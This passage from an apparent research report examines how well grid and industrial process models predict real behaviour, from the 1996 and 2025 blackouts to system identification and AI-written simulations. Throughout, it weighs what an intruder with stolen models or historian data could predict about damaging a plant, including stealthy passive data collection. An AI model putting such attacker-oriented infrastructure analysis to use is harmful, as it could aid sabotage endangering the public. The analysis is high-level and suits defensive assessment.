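With a damping of −7.62 percent, each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before. The revised model gives a factor of about 1.5. Other engineers who ran the standard model found a damping of plus 8.1 percent, at which each swing shrinks to about 60 percent of the previous one. The revised model therefore slightly underestimated how fast the swings grew, while the standard model predicted that they would die out, with no blackout.

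Even the revised model did not predict the whole event. Kosterev and colleagues had to enter the disconnection of the McNary generators, and they also allowed for an operator's intervention at another plant. Their tests showed that the grid would have remained stable if the McNary generators had kept running. Someone using the same model the day before the event would have had no reason to enter that malfunction.

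### Two models that fit the same recording

A discussion printed with the paper shows that a good match can prove little. Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs also reproduced the growing swings, without simulating any motors, by changing other assumptions about how demand responds to voltage. They thought that the direct-current line had some influence but was not the fundamental cause, and that adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in southern California would have prevented the instability.

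Kosterev and colleagues objected that their critics had chosen the demand model to produce the swings, without estimating what was actually connected to the grid. They warned that a model tuned to one day's conditions might fail on another. Their case was stronger, because hot weather is a good reason to expect air conditioners to be running. But they too had adjusted the demand to improve the match, after their other changes still left the simulated grid too stable. The recording alone was not enough to choose between the two explanations, which led to different remedies.

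Another engineer, John Hauer, wrote that a working group had reported nearly all the same modelling problems years before the blackout. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the industry had approved the recommendations of such groups but had not carried them out. The planners' model was wrong partly because nobody had taken the time to correct it.

*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that rules later required power plants in the West to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years. Repeated corrections are needed because small differences between the model and the grid accumulate, which Allen and Kosterev's *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013) calls "drift". A stolen or purchased model would drift in the same way, and its user would have no test results to correct it with.

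### Solar farms that switched off unexpectedly

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries mostly connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters run by software. Models have predicted the behavior of this equipment poorly, even though the software does the same thing every time. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports more than 15,000 MW of unexpected generation losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

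More detailed models were not necessarily more accurate. After a disturbance near Odessa, Texas, in 2022, investigators looked at plants with a combined output of about 1,700 MW. Some of the plants' models were the simple kind used to plan a whole grid, and others calculated the electrical waveforms in detail. ESIG, an association of energy systems engineers, reports that no model of either kind could reproduce how its own plant had behaved.

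Models can mispredict real equipment partly because of its settings. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* notes that inverters can disconnect because of how they are configured, even when the equipment is under no physical stress. A model that includes only the hardware's limits can show a plant still running after the real one has disconnected.

Owners also submit the wrong models. In a slide presentation for NERC, Quint describes a developer who knowingly submitted a generic model that "looks good" instead of the manufacturer's model, to pass the grid company's checks. Quint calls studies based on default models "as good as useless" for reliability. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7 percent of owners submit both a standard model and a manufacturer's model. So even an intruder who copied a grid company's files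 might get a model that doesn't match the real plant.

The published failures make models look slightly worse than they are. According to *Planning and Modeling IBR-Dominant Systems* (Shattuck, 2025), none of the plants affected in ten major disturbances that NERC has reported on had a model that matched its performance. But plants entered these reports because they had behaved unexpectedly. An owner with an accurate model could have found and fixed the problem beforehand, and a plant that stays connected doesn't appear in a report on plants that disconnected. The ten cases show that bad models are common and have consequences, but not what share of all models are bad.

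### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because voltages rose too high. Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Shortly after 12:32, voltages in Spain began to climb, and plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage higher and more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that more than 2.5 GW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds.

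ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 Iberian blackout. The panel's findings count against any model that assumes plants follow the rules. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists many protection settings that diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Several large conventional generators supplied the reactive power expected of them less than 75 percent of the time. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that such mismatches had also occurred before the day of the blackout.

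The point where a plant measured its voltage also mattered. Some protection devices measured it inside the plant or behind a transformer, while grid operators watched the voltage on the transmission lines. Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* that two standard ways of checking a grid's security leave these devices out. A full simulation includes them only if someone has modelled them. The transmission voltage can therefore look acceptable on a screen or in a model while a plant is about to disconnect. The float switch in the water tank causes the same kind of error.

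Some of the missing equipment was rooftop solar, which disconnected as voltages rose. Most of these systems were too small for the transmission operator or the local networks to monitor. Power Magazine also reports that 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

One finding favours vendor models. In several cases, the generators' voltage-support settings appeared to be the manufacturer's defaults, which did not give the full range required by the grid rules. A model left at those defaults would have matched the real settings better than one based on the rules. Defaults can be a good guess because the engineers who install equipment often leave them unchanged.

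Simulation was much more useful after the event. The panel used it to conclude that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning machinery would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. A team at the Comillas university reconstructed the grid as it had been at 12:30. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports that this model could lose about 1,270 MW of generation before voltages went out of control. In reality, 1,085 MW had been lost after the second large disconnection and 1,635 MW after the third, after which the grid collapsed.

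This is a good match, but the team already knew the outcome, and Endesa and Iberdrola, two utilities with an interest in the findings, had commissioned the work and supplied the data. Rouco says public information would not have been enough for the study. An outsider might have had the same software and equations but would not have known which lines and generators were in service at 12:30.

Albustami and Taha propose a way for grid operators to check for such cascades in advance. Their method calculates the voltage at each protection device and flags plants for which the data are too poor to reach a conclusion. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time allowed. They checked it against more detailed simulations, so the result shows that the fast calculation agrees with a slower one. Whether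 either would have warned the Spanish operator depends on having the right protection settings, and getting those was the original difficulty.

### The Aurora test

Blackouts test how well a model predicts a grid's response, but they seldom show what would break, because protection systems normally disconnect a machine before it is damaged. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory deliberately wrecked a 27-ton generator to find out whether a cyberattack could physically damage such equipment. CNN, which reported on the test that year, obtained a video that shows the generator shaking and smoking.

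The researchers probably expected this result. Dale Peterson's blog (2014) quotes a government progress report, released years later, that calls the experiment a "large scale validation test" of a vulnerability. An engineer who joined a Defense Department team on the problem in 2011 argues in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the damage came from a physical effect protection engineers already understood, and that the test did not demonstrate malware. Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* says every first-year electrical engineering student learns about this effect.

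If that is right, a textbook model was enough to predict that the generator was at risk. The test added proof that a real machine would fail and a video that non-engineers could understand. The rubble from the centrifuge tests served a similar purpose in the White House.

People disagreed from the start about how far the result applies to other generators. Unnamed sources told CNN that the same attack would work against the huge generators that supply the country's electricity. The Defense Department took the danger seriously enough to support protective hardware at two utilities, partly to show that the hardware would not make the supply less reliable. Much of the industry resisted, but this is weak evidence about whether the attack would work on other generators, because a utility can believe in a danger and still not want to install an unfamiliar device.

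The basic physics applies to generators of any size, so the test is relevant to other machines. But the destruction of one generator doesn't show how much stress a larger one would survive, because the larger one has a different shaft and windings and may have different protection. An engineer could calculate the forces on the larger machine with a standard model, but predicting damage would also require knowing the strength and condition of its parts and its protection settings.

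### Factory settings and local knowledge

Ready-made models are most useful to an attacker for predicting how a process responds. The planners' 1996 model had sound physics, and once it had the right controls, it reproduced the frequency of the swings to within about 7 percent. A single plant has far fewer machines than a grid, so there is less to get wrong in modeling it. But chemical companies seldom have to disclose faults they find in their simulators, so we can't assume that the error figures from a grid hold for a refinery.

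The models also give some idea of timing if nothing intervenes, but they are much worse at predicting whether something will. In the tank example, the equation is accurate for almost four minutes but does not account for the switch. An ordinary process model also does not cover whether code will run on a controller or how staff will behave.

Model errors can make an attack look either easier or harder than it is. In 1996 and in the inverter cases, the models made the grid look sturdier than it was, so an attacker relying on them would have underestimated the chance of a blackout. Protection that acts early disconnects a machine, which makes it harder to wreck. A model without local protection will therefore tend to overestimate the damage an attacker could do, and it may underestimate how much equipment they could switch off.

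Vendor models are more useful for standardised equipment because the user has to guess less. A packaged refrigeration unit can come from one maker with its compressor, controller and built-in protection already matched. If the owner leaves the factory settings alone, the maker's model may describe most of the unit quite well, and it will describe the same unit at hundreds of other sites. The user has to guess much more about a refinery that contractors have assembled and rebuilt over 40 years. Langner's claim that knowledge of one plant carries over to others is therefore strongest for packaged units, and the doubts of Green and colleagues apply most to refineries of this kind.

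## Fitting a model to recorded plant data

Nobody sells an accurate ready-made model of a refinery that contractors have rebuilt for 40 years, but the refinery's historian may hold years of recordings. Engineers can use such data to estimate the unknown numbers in a process model, a procedure called system identification. The fitted model describes the plant at the time of the recordings, including its worn pumps and narrowed pipes, so an attacker with a copy of the historian would have less to guess.

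How good the model can be depends less on the amount of data than on what happened at the plant during the recording.

### Estimating two numbers

A very simple model predicts each reading from the one before:

y(k) = a·y(k−1) + b·u(k−1) + e(k)

Here y(k) is a reading at time step k, such as the level in a tank, and u(k−1) is the input one step earlier, such as the inflow, both expressed as deviations from their usual values. The number a is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, b is the effect of the input, and e(k) is noise, meaning everything the model doesn't explain.

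Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. A level that is 10 cm too high will be 9 cm too high at the next step if the inflow is normal. If someone raises the inflow by one unit and leaves it there, the level eventually settles b/(1−a) = 5 cm higher.

An engineer who doesn't know a and b can estimate them by least squares, choosing the pair that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. The past readings and inputs go into a table Φ, with a row [y(k−1), u(k−1)] for each time step, and the readings that followed go into a column Y. The estimates are then (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY. Their covariance, which measures how uncertain they are, is approximately σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

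In the simplest case, where a is already known, the variance of the estimate of b is σ² divided by the sum of the squared inputs. With noise of 1 cm and 1,000 readings, an input that typically varies by one unit gives a standard error of about 0.03, small compared with 0.5. If the input typically varies by only 0.01 units, the standard error is about 3, and the engineer can't tell whether more inflow raises or lowers the level. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 again by recording for longer would take 10,000 times as many readings.

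Excitation is variation in the inputs that is sufficient to show how a process responds. *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) formally requires the covariance matrix of the recorded data to have full rank, meaning that no column of Φ is a linear combination of the others.

Well-run plants provide little excitation because engineers design continuous processes to run at a steady state. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a set of guidelines for working with process data, advises analysts to remove long steady stretches before fitting a dynamic model, since they add no useful information about the dynamics. A few hours of disturbed operation can therefore be more useful for fitting than a year of steady operation.

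Steady readings can still determine some of a model's constants. The open water tank follows A dh/dt = q − c√h. When the level is constant, the left side is zero, so a single steady reading of 4 m at 20 litres a second gives the drain constant, c = 0.01 in SI units. It doesn't give the floor area A, because A is multiplied by zero. Someone with only steady readings would know where the level ends up but not whether it takes minutes or hours to get there.

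### The feedback problem

Controllers cause a different difficulty. They change the inputs in response to the readings, so inputs and readings move together. Suppose a controller follows the fixed rule u = −K·y, so that it reduces the inflow in proportion to how far the level is too high. Putting this rule into the model gives

y(k) = (a − bK)·y(k−1) + e(k)

The recordings now depend only on a − bK. With K = 0.4, the pair a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 gives 0.7, and so does the pair a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. Both models fit any recording equally well, however long it is. In the least-squares formula, the second column of Φ is −0.4 times the first, so ΦᵀΦ has no inverse.

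The two models' predictions differ as soon as someone overrides the controller. If the input stays one unit higher, the first predicts an eventual rise of 5 cm and the second a rise of 1.25 cm. An attacker who sends false commands to a valve overrides the controller in this way, so the recordings are least informative about the situation the attacker cares about.

*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) analyses this example and notes that knowing *K* doesn't help. Already knowing the value of *a* does help, as does having data from periods when *K* had different values. At *K* = 0.8 the two models would give 0.5 and 0.6, so the recordings could distinguish them. For electricity demand on a grid, *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) similarly states that identification isn't feasible with constant feedback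 and no outside disturbance.

Some methods return a wrong model instead of failing. Gustavsson and colleagues show that methods based on correlation can return the inverse of the controller's rule instead of a model of the process. For example, a thermostat runs the heating hardest on the coldest days, so a careless analyst might conclude that heating makes houses cold, mistaking a model of the thermostat for a model of the house.

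A good method can fit an accurate model to data recorded under feedback if the set point varies enough. *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a university lecture by Enqvist, compares several methods on 10,000 samples from one control loop whose set point kept changing. A model with the right structure for the process but too simple a description of the noise gave a biased result, while one with a more flexible noise description was accurate.

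Real controllers are usually more complicated than u = −K·y, and delays in the process can weaken the link between input and reading. In principle, ordinary disturbances may then be enough to identify the process even if the set point never changes. Shardt and Huang report that this works only with sufficiently long delays or fast sampling. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes an indirect neural-network method for processes under feedback, but it still requires an external excitation signal and a known controller.

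Engineers usually avoid these problems by running planned experiments in which they change the inputs. An intruder who did the same would disturb a live plant, and somebody might notice. Sá, Prado and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, describe the alternative of only listening to the traffic. They consider it stealthy but slow, and possibly useless while the process is steady. The resulting model can also go out of date quickly if the plant changes.

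### Sampling and compression

Even when a lot happens at a plant in a day, the recorded data may capture it poorly. A data historian stores readings at intervals, so it misses anything that begins and ends between two readings. Many historians also compress their data by replacing readings that lie close to a straight line with the line itself.

Both practices date from a time when storage was expensive. Control Global criticized engineers in 2019 for still accepting 10-second sampling and a 1 percent compression threshold out of habit. For a tank with a level range of 5 m, 1 percent is 5 cm. If a valve opens for 30 seconds and lets in an extra litre a second, the level rises by 1.5 cm, and a historian with that threshold may not record the change. Anyone who later fitted a model to the archive might conclude that the valve has no effect.

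In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three recordings of liquid flows at BP plants by various factors to measure what was lost. Each original recording was uncompressed and almost three hours long, with a reading every 10 seconds. One of the flows swung up and down about once every 20 readings. At a compression factor of 10, where the historian keeps a tenth of the readings, the straight lines between the kept readings were too long to follow all the swings. Compression also reduced the variance of the flows and slightly shifted their averages.

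Compression also made two of the three recordings look non-linear. Both passed a statistical test for linearity before compression and failed it once the compression factor exceeded 3. An analyst working from the archive could therefore build a complicated model to explain non-linearity that the historian had introduced.

Thornhill and colleagues suggest that analysts may use data with a compression factor of up to 3, with caution. They then examined an archive from a Celanese plant in Canada, where only five of 21 signals met this standard. The highest factor was 93.8. Another signal's 1,500 apparent readings consisted of 36 straight lines. The data had been extracted at longer intervals than the original ones, so even these factors were underestimates, and the missing detail could not be recovered.

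These tests covered averages, variances and measures of control performance. Thornhill and colleagues did not fit process models to the compressed data, so their results don't show how far off the estimates of a and b would have been. The archive is more than 20 years old, and they mention that newer historians were beginning to store everything. Depending on the plant, compression can be a serious obstacle or none at all, and an attacker would find out only after seeing the data.

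### Searching years of records

If most records are uninformative, the obvious remedy is to search a long archive for the informative ones. At one chemical plant, a program searched 37 months of uncompressed data from 195 control loops, almost 1.15 billion readings, for stretches in which an input or set point had moved and the process had noticeably responded. About 1.45 percent of the readings came from such stretches.

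That is still about 16 days per loop on average, though the loops varied widely. The program found many useful stretches for flows, because operators often changed the set points, but most loops spent their time at a steady state. It also found every stretch in which the plant's engineers had run experiments. Models fitted to the data it selected were very similar to those from the experiments.

So a long archive can contain enough data for a decent model of a single loop, and the search took less than three hours on a desktop computer. The program treated each loop as linear and independent, which is good enough for tuning a controller, but in the simulated chemical plants that Krotofil and others studied, much of the difficulty came from how loops affected one another.

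Shardt and Brooks, in *Automated System Identification in Mineral Processing Industries*, tried a similar search on a process with many interacting inputs. At the Mount Isa mines in Australia, flotation cells use air bubbles and chemicals to separate zinc from ground ore. Shardt and Brooks used 31 days of historian data, with 43 signals recorded at one-minute intervals. A search using all the signals at once produced nothing useful because some of them moved together. Models built from four smaller selections of signals explained between 13 and 38 percent of the variation in the concentrate's zinc content. The selection based on expert knowledge of the process was among the worst, at 13 percent.

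Shardt and Brooks considered these models good enough for their purpose of giving control software a rough starting point. An attacker would need a far better model to predict whether a vessel would reach a dangerous state. A month is a short record, and a longer one would probably have helped. But Shardt and Brooks also list problems that more data may not solve quickly, such as controllers in the wrong mode, valves stuck at their limits and unreliable analysers.

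Using all of a larger archive can even make the fit worse. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) warns that the uninformative parts of one very long record swamp the informative parts. In its example, which uses archived gas turbine data, no single data set was completely informative, but several together were enough to calculate a model. Old upsets and restarts are likely to be among the most valuable parts of an archive, because the inputs moved a long way and sometimes nobody was correcting them.

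### Outside the recorded range

A model can fit years of normal operating data and still mispredict the effects of an attack, because an attack that damages equipment usually pushes the process into conditions it rarely reaches. For the water tank, a linear model fitted near 4 m predicts that the level will settle at 6.0 m if the inflow rises by 25 percent, while the full equation predicts 6.25 m. Both predictions are above the tank's rim at 5 m, which neither the linear model nor the full equation includes.

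The linear model is still fairly accurate, predicting that the water will reach 5 m after 554 seconds, compared with 544 seconds for the full equation. Someone who knew about the rim from a drawing could use either to predict when the water would overflow. Using a straight line instead of a square root matters much less here than leaving out the rim, which recordings from lower levels can't reveal.

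A plant can also move outside the range of the data during ordinary operation. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes a model of the pressure at the bottom of an oil well, which engineers had to build from historical records alone. The well was steady most of the time, so they had to look for a period when the data varied enough to fit the model. In that period, the pressure was roughly 75 to 80 kgf/cm² (about 74 to 78 bar). For more than a month immediately afterwards, the well ran at around 85 kgf/cm², where its settled behaviour was quite different. The engineers could partly make up for this with steady readings from many operating points, but they had those readings only because the well had operated at those points.

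### A test on real overflowing tanks

Researchers can compare model-fitting methods using data from a small laboratory rig. A pump feeds an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and the task is to predict the lower tank's level from the pump signal. According to *Cascaded Tanks*, the official description of this benchmark, the difficulty comes from overflow and relatively short records. The fitting and testing records each contain 1,024 readings taken four seconds apart, which is a little over an hour of data.

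Giordano and Sjöberg (2018), in *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification*, tested models in two ways. In one-step prediction, the model receives the latest real reading each time. In simulation, it runs on its own from start to finish. A linear model had a typical error of 0.051 volts on the level sensor in one-step prediction. In simulation, even their best model, which was based on physics, had an error of 0.25 volts. A rehearsal needs a simulation, so good one-step results, like those for the learned models of the SWaT plant, are weak evidence that a model would be useful for one.

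*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) and *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) collect published results for the simulation test. The table shows some of these results and two from researchers' own reports.

| Model | Error in simulation (volts) |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.59 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.49 |
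| Network chosen by an AI agent (Piga and Forgione) | 0.298 |
| Best physics-based model of Giordano and Sjöberg | 0.25 |
| Physics-based model with a rule for overflow | 0.18 |

The model with the smallest error was explicitly programmed with what happens when a tank overflows. The neural networks had to infer this from the recordings and did so less well, even though the rig does overflow. Records from a real plant might contain no overflows.

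The AI agent's result comes from *ASIA*, in which Piga and Forgione (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a plain-English description of the task and let it choose, program and test models without help. It tried 15 versions, including some based on the tank equations, and settled on a type of neural network that suits processes whose disturbances die away. The model's error was in line with the best published results. Fitting a model normally takes an expert a good deal of trial and error, so an agent could greatly reduce the effort.

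The benchmark is public and widely studied, though, and Piga and Forgione mention the risk that knowledge of it leaked into the result. In a second trial, on a small drone, the agent also did much better than a random search. The agent could choose the model, but it depended on data from a proper experiment run by people, in which most of the training flights used motor commands intended to make the drone respond in many different ways.

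### Adding physics to neural networks

Since the best tank model contained physics, physical laws might also fill the gaps in a plant's records. A physics-informed neural network learns from data and also receives a penalty whenever its predictions violate a given equation. Two papers from 2026 report quite different results for such networks outside their training range.

*Comparison of a Parametric Physics-Informed Neural Network and a Tensorial Reduced-Order Model* (2026) simulated the wave that follows a dam break. The neural network was trained on upstream water depths of 10 to 28, and it also tracked the wave well at 9, 29 and 32. These depths are not far outside the training range, and the same shallow-water equations apply to all of them.

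*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) used a standard diffusion problem with a known exact solution. A basic physics-informed network explained 97 percent of the variation at times later than those in its training data, but only 60 percent at earlier times. The paper calls this a failure that a user without the exact solution could not detect. An attacker modeling somebody else's plant would not have an exact solution.

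Adding physics to a model helps most when the equation is known and continues to hold. The tank equation is reliable from an empty tank up to the rim, so a model that includes it needs little data to predict levels that nobody has recorded. But a network can't learn the height of the rim from a penalty for breaking that equation.

Hybrid models combine a physics-based model with a learned correction for what the physics doesn't explain. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), a linear model, a neural network and a hybrid all became less accurate in conditions outside their training data. The hybrid sometimes outperformed the neural network, but it couldn't fully make up for the missing data. Its correction was learned from the same limited data, so there was no particular reason to expect it to be accurate in other conditions.

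### Time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models are trained on huge datasets from many fields and can forecast a series that wasn't in their training data, much as a language model continues an unfamiliar text. In principle, they could use patterns learned from thousands of other processes to model a plant with poor records.

In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated houses with heat pumps. They gave Chronos-2, one of these models, up to 21 days of records from a house under normal automatic control, and it forecast the room temperature over the next 24 hours very accurately. They then asked it to predict the effect of supplying water 6 degrees warmer than planned. The simulated room warmed up, but Chronos-2 predicted essentially no change.

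Chronos-2 could forecast well without capturing the heat pump's effect on temperature, because the temperature follows a regular pattern under normal control. A simple linear model fitted to the same 21 days captured a significant part of that effect, so the records contained some information about the response that Chronos-2 failed to use.

Amria and colleagues scored models by comparing their predicted responses to heating changes with the true responses. A score of 1 means the predicted response has the right size, and 0 means the model predicts no response. Longer records from normal operation improved the forecasts but not this score. Records from a period when the heating varied strongly and irregularly raised the score toward 1. Even then, the linear model was usually better if it had enough data.

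*FactoryNet* (2026), which presents a large collection of industrial data, offers a possible explanation. Most foundation models have trained on financial, ecological and web data, and the paper hypothesizes that they haven't learned how machines respond to commands. Amria and colleagues' results support this only in part. Chronos-2 could infer the response when the records showed it clearly, so its general training wasn't the main obstacle. But extra training on other houses, especially ones with strongly varied heating, improved the score. The best version needed only one day of normal records to produce a substantial response, though its score stayed well below 1 and didn't rise with more days of the same kind.

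The models also ran the heating in 17 houses that were not part of the training. With two days of normal records, the original Chronos-2 balanced comfort and energy use better than the linear model, but with five days it did worse. A foundation model is thus most useful when there is too little data to fit anything else, as there would be for an intruder who had access for only a short time.

The extra training helps in the same way as knowing a does in the feedback problem, because experience from similar systems supplies a number that the local records can't. It helps more when the systems are more alike, and houses with heat pumps have much more in common than refineries do. A company that ran hundreds of identical refrigeration units could probably train a good model of all of them from experiments on a few. But the training data would also have to include the events of interest, such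 as compressor failures, and no owner lets a compressor fail just to record how it happens.

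## How well AI systems write engineering simulations

Piga and Forgione's AI agent chose a model to fit recordings from two tanks. Other researchers give agents the larger task of writing a whole simulation from a description, sometimes with drawings or data. In these studies, an agent is an AI model that can also run software, read the results and revise its work.

Reports of success can mean quite different things. Suppose an agent writes a simulation of the open water tank:

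- The code runs if the software accepts it and produces a curve for the water level.
- The equations are physically consistent if all the water that flows in either flows out or raises the level. A program with a wrong sign can run without errors while water appears from nowhere.
- The simulation agrees with a reference if it settles at 4 m, as an expert's model does.
- It agrees with the real plant if it settles where the real water does. With scale in the drain, that is 4.94 m.

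A simulation could run, conserve water and match the expert's model exactly, and still be almost a metre out.

### Code that runs

A flowsheet is a model of a chemical plant that calculates what flows through each piece of equipment. *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on 82 flowsheet requests that were not in the agents' training data. Each request combined a short text with a process diagram. Software checked the work after every stage and sent errors back for repair. In 75 cases (91.5 percent), the flowsheet passed all the checks and the software could solve it. The agents used fairly small AI models that a company can run on its own hardware.

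A solved flowsheet may predict less than one would expect. Given a two-sentence request for a plant that turns toluene into benzene, the agents produced seven units with seven connections and set the reactor to convert 75 percent of the toluene. Engineers often fix the conversion in early design, when they are deciding what a reactor should achieve. But the simulation then does not calculate how the conversion would change if the reactor ran too hot.

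In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents using Claude Opus 5.5 designed a whole plant that makes 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. From a written brief, they produced a working simulation, piping drawings, a 3D layout and a draft safety study in a few days. Here too, several reactors and separators used conversions and splits that the agents had entered. The simulation software could not run either recommended method for calculating the properties of the high-pressure gas mixture, so the agents used another and recorded the decision.

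Both examples are chemical flowsheets. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 101 tasks in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating how machines and their controls behave over time. The tasks covered ten fields, from batteries to aircraft, and each system tried every task three times. The best system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, delivered a file in 94.7 percent of attempts. The file ran in 86.5 percent of attempts, and in 76.9 percent it also had the required parts and connections and produced usable output.

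### Models that create energy

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave sixteen AI models descriptions of several devices and data recorded from them, and asked the models to write simulations in Modelica. One device was a battery-driven electric motor that turns a load through a gear. A small AI model wrote a simulation of it whose error was at most 1.03 times the sensor noise, which is about as good as a fit can be. But the simulated motor delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy in 20 seconds while taking in only 31.4 kJ of electrical energy.

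A turning motor generates a voltage proportional to its speed, v = kₑω, and a torque proportional to its current, τ = kₜi. It takes in electrical power v·i = kₑωi and gives out mechanical power τ·ω = kₜiω, so output divided by input is kₜ/kₑ. In a permanent-magnet motor the two constants are equal, so the ratio is 1. The agent mistakenly estimated them separately and got kₑ = 0.614 and kₜ = 1.158, a ratio of 1.89.

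The recordings could not reveal this, because they contained only the battery current and the speed. The current follows

L di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. If all four constants, U, R, L and kₑ, are too small by the same factor, the factor cancels and the current stays exactly the same. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped. A voltmeter on the battery would have, since the simulated voltage was only a little over half the real one. Comparing the power going in with the power coming out also exposes the error, and needs no measurement at all.

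Such errors were rare. Of the 68 simulations with a motor of this kind that Frochte and Schmidt could check, 67 conserved energy. Most used a ready-made Modelica library motor component, which has a single constant for both equations. When an agent builds a simulation from tested components, much of the simulation's physical consistency comes from the work of the people who wrote those components.

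### Agreement with a reference simulation

Most benchmarks compare an agent's simulation with one written by experts, because this takes little effort and is easy to repeat. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) did this for factories, with 18 tasks ranging from a single machine to production lines with published data. A valid model had to match the reference within 5 percent for output and machine use, and within 15 percent for waiting times and stocks of parts. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved this in 93 of 108 attempts.

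Two attempts hit a length limit. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call the remaining errors silent, because the models ran normally but gave wrong answers. Only comparison with the references revealed them all. These simulations track parts moving between machines and do not model pressure or temperature, so the result does not transfer directly to a boiler.

Agents have done less well on physical systems, though some of these results come from older AI models. SimuVerity scores each working simulation on up to six aspects, including accuracy, robustness and response to disturbances, under conditions that the agent has not seen. It combines the scores by multiplication, so one bad result lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, 90 on one aspect and 10 on another give 30, not 50. Opus 4.8 averaged 42.9 out of 100, while the experts' own simulations averaged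 96. The 42.9 is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and nobody has published a SimuVerity score for Opus 5.5, the model that did so well on factories.

The software around an AI model also affects how well it writes simulations. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) compared two such programs on 232 Modelica tasks, with a limit of about 15 minutes each. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. One was Claude Code, a general programming tool. The other was Wang's own Pufibara, which keeps a list of the engineering requirements and records which version of the simulation model each test result belongs to. When writing new simulation models, Pufibara passed 32 of 50 tests and Claude Code passed 26.

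On the 38 hardest of these tasks, Claude Code delivered 21 models that ran but behaved wrongly, while Pufibara delivered four. Pufibara passed only six more tasks than Claude Code, so it apparently also failed more often in ways that a user would notice. Wang ran each task once and designed both Pufibara and the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Results for fluid flow have also improved quickly. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) counts a simulation as successful only if it runs and its numerical results match the reference. The best published score was 0.625 on its 16 advanced cases, which experts wrote for OpenFOAM, a free fluid flow simulator. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that an agent called FlamePilot clearly beat that score a few months later. In structural analysis, Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues found in *FEM-Bench* (2025) that leading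 AI models did not reliably solve every task in a fairly simple set.

Some benchmarks are easier than real plants in the ways that matter most for this question. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI models on water networks with their control rules removed, and on small tank systems with simulated faults, such as leaking valves, removed. In the 1996 blackout, controls and operating conditions accounted for most of the errors in the planners' model.

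Similarity to a reference model can also be misleading. Experts sorted 95 of Opus 4.8's SimuVerity models by how closely their structure resembled the experts' version. Seven of the 39 closest matches scored zero. Among models that had all the required parts, those with a clearly different structure averaged 61, and the closest matches averaged 60. Connection scores in CRAFTS averaged 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, but some of the differences may be valid alternatives rather than errors.

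The reference may also contain mistakes. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira asked an agent to rebuild a simulation of a robotic welding workshop from a published study. The agent's models disagreed with the experts' published model, and the comparison exposed an error in the latter. Once the error was corrected, the models agreed within 1 percent. Comparing independently written models is a good way to find programming errors, but if both follow the same description, they will share any mistake in it.

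### Agreement with measurements

None of these studies compares an AI-written simulation with measurements from a working industrial plant. The closest is a laboratory test by Frochte and Schmidt on a switching magnet, a small device in which a coil pulls a metal plate shut. The magnet's builder had measured it and helped judge the results. In 14 of 35 attempts, an AI agent delivered a model that reproduced all nine measured features on a checklist, such as closing times and peak speeds.

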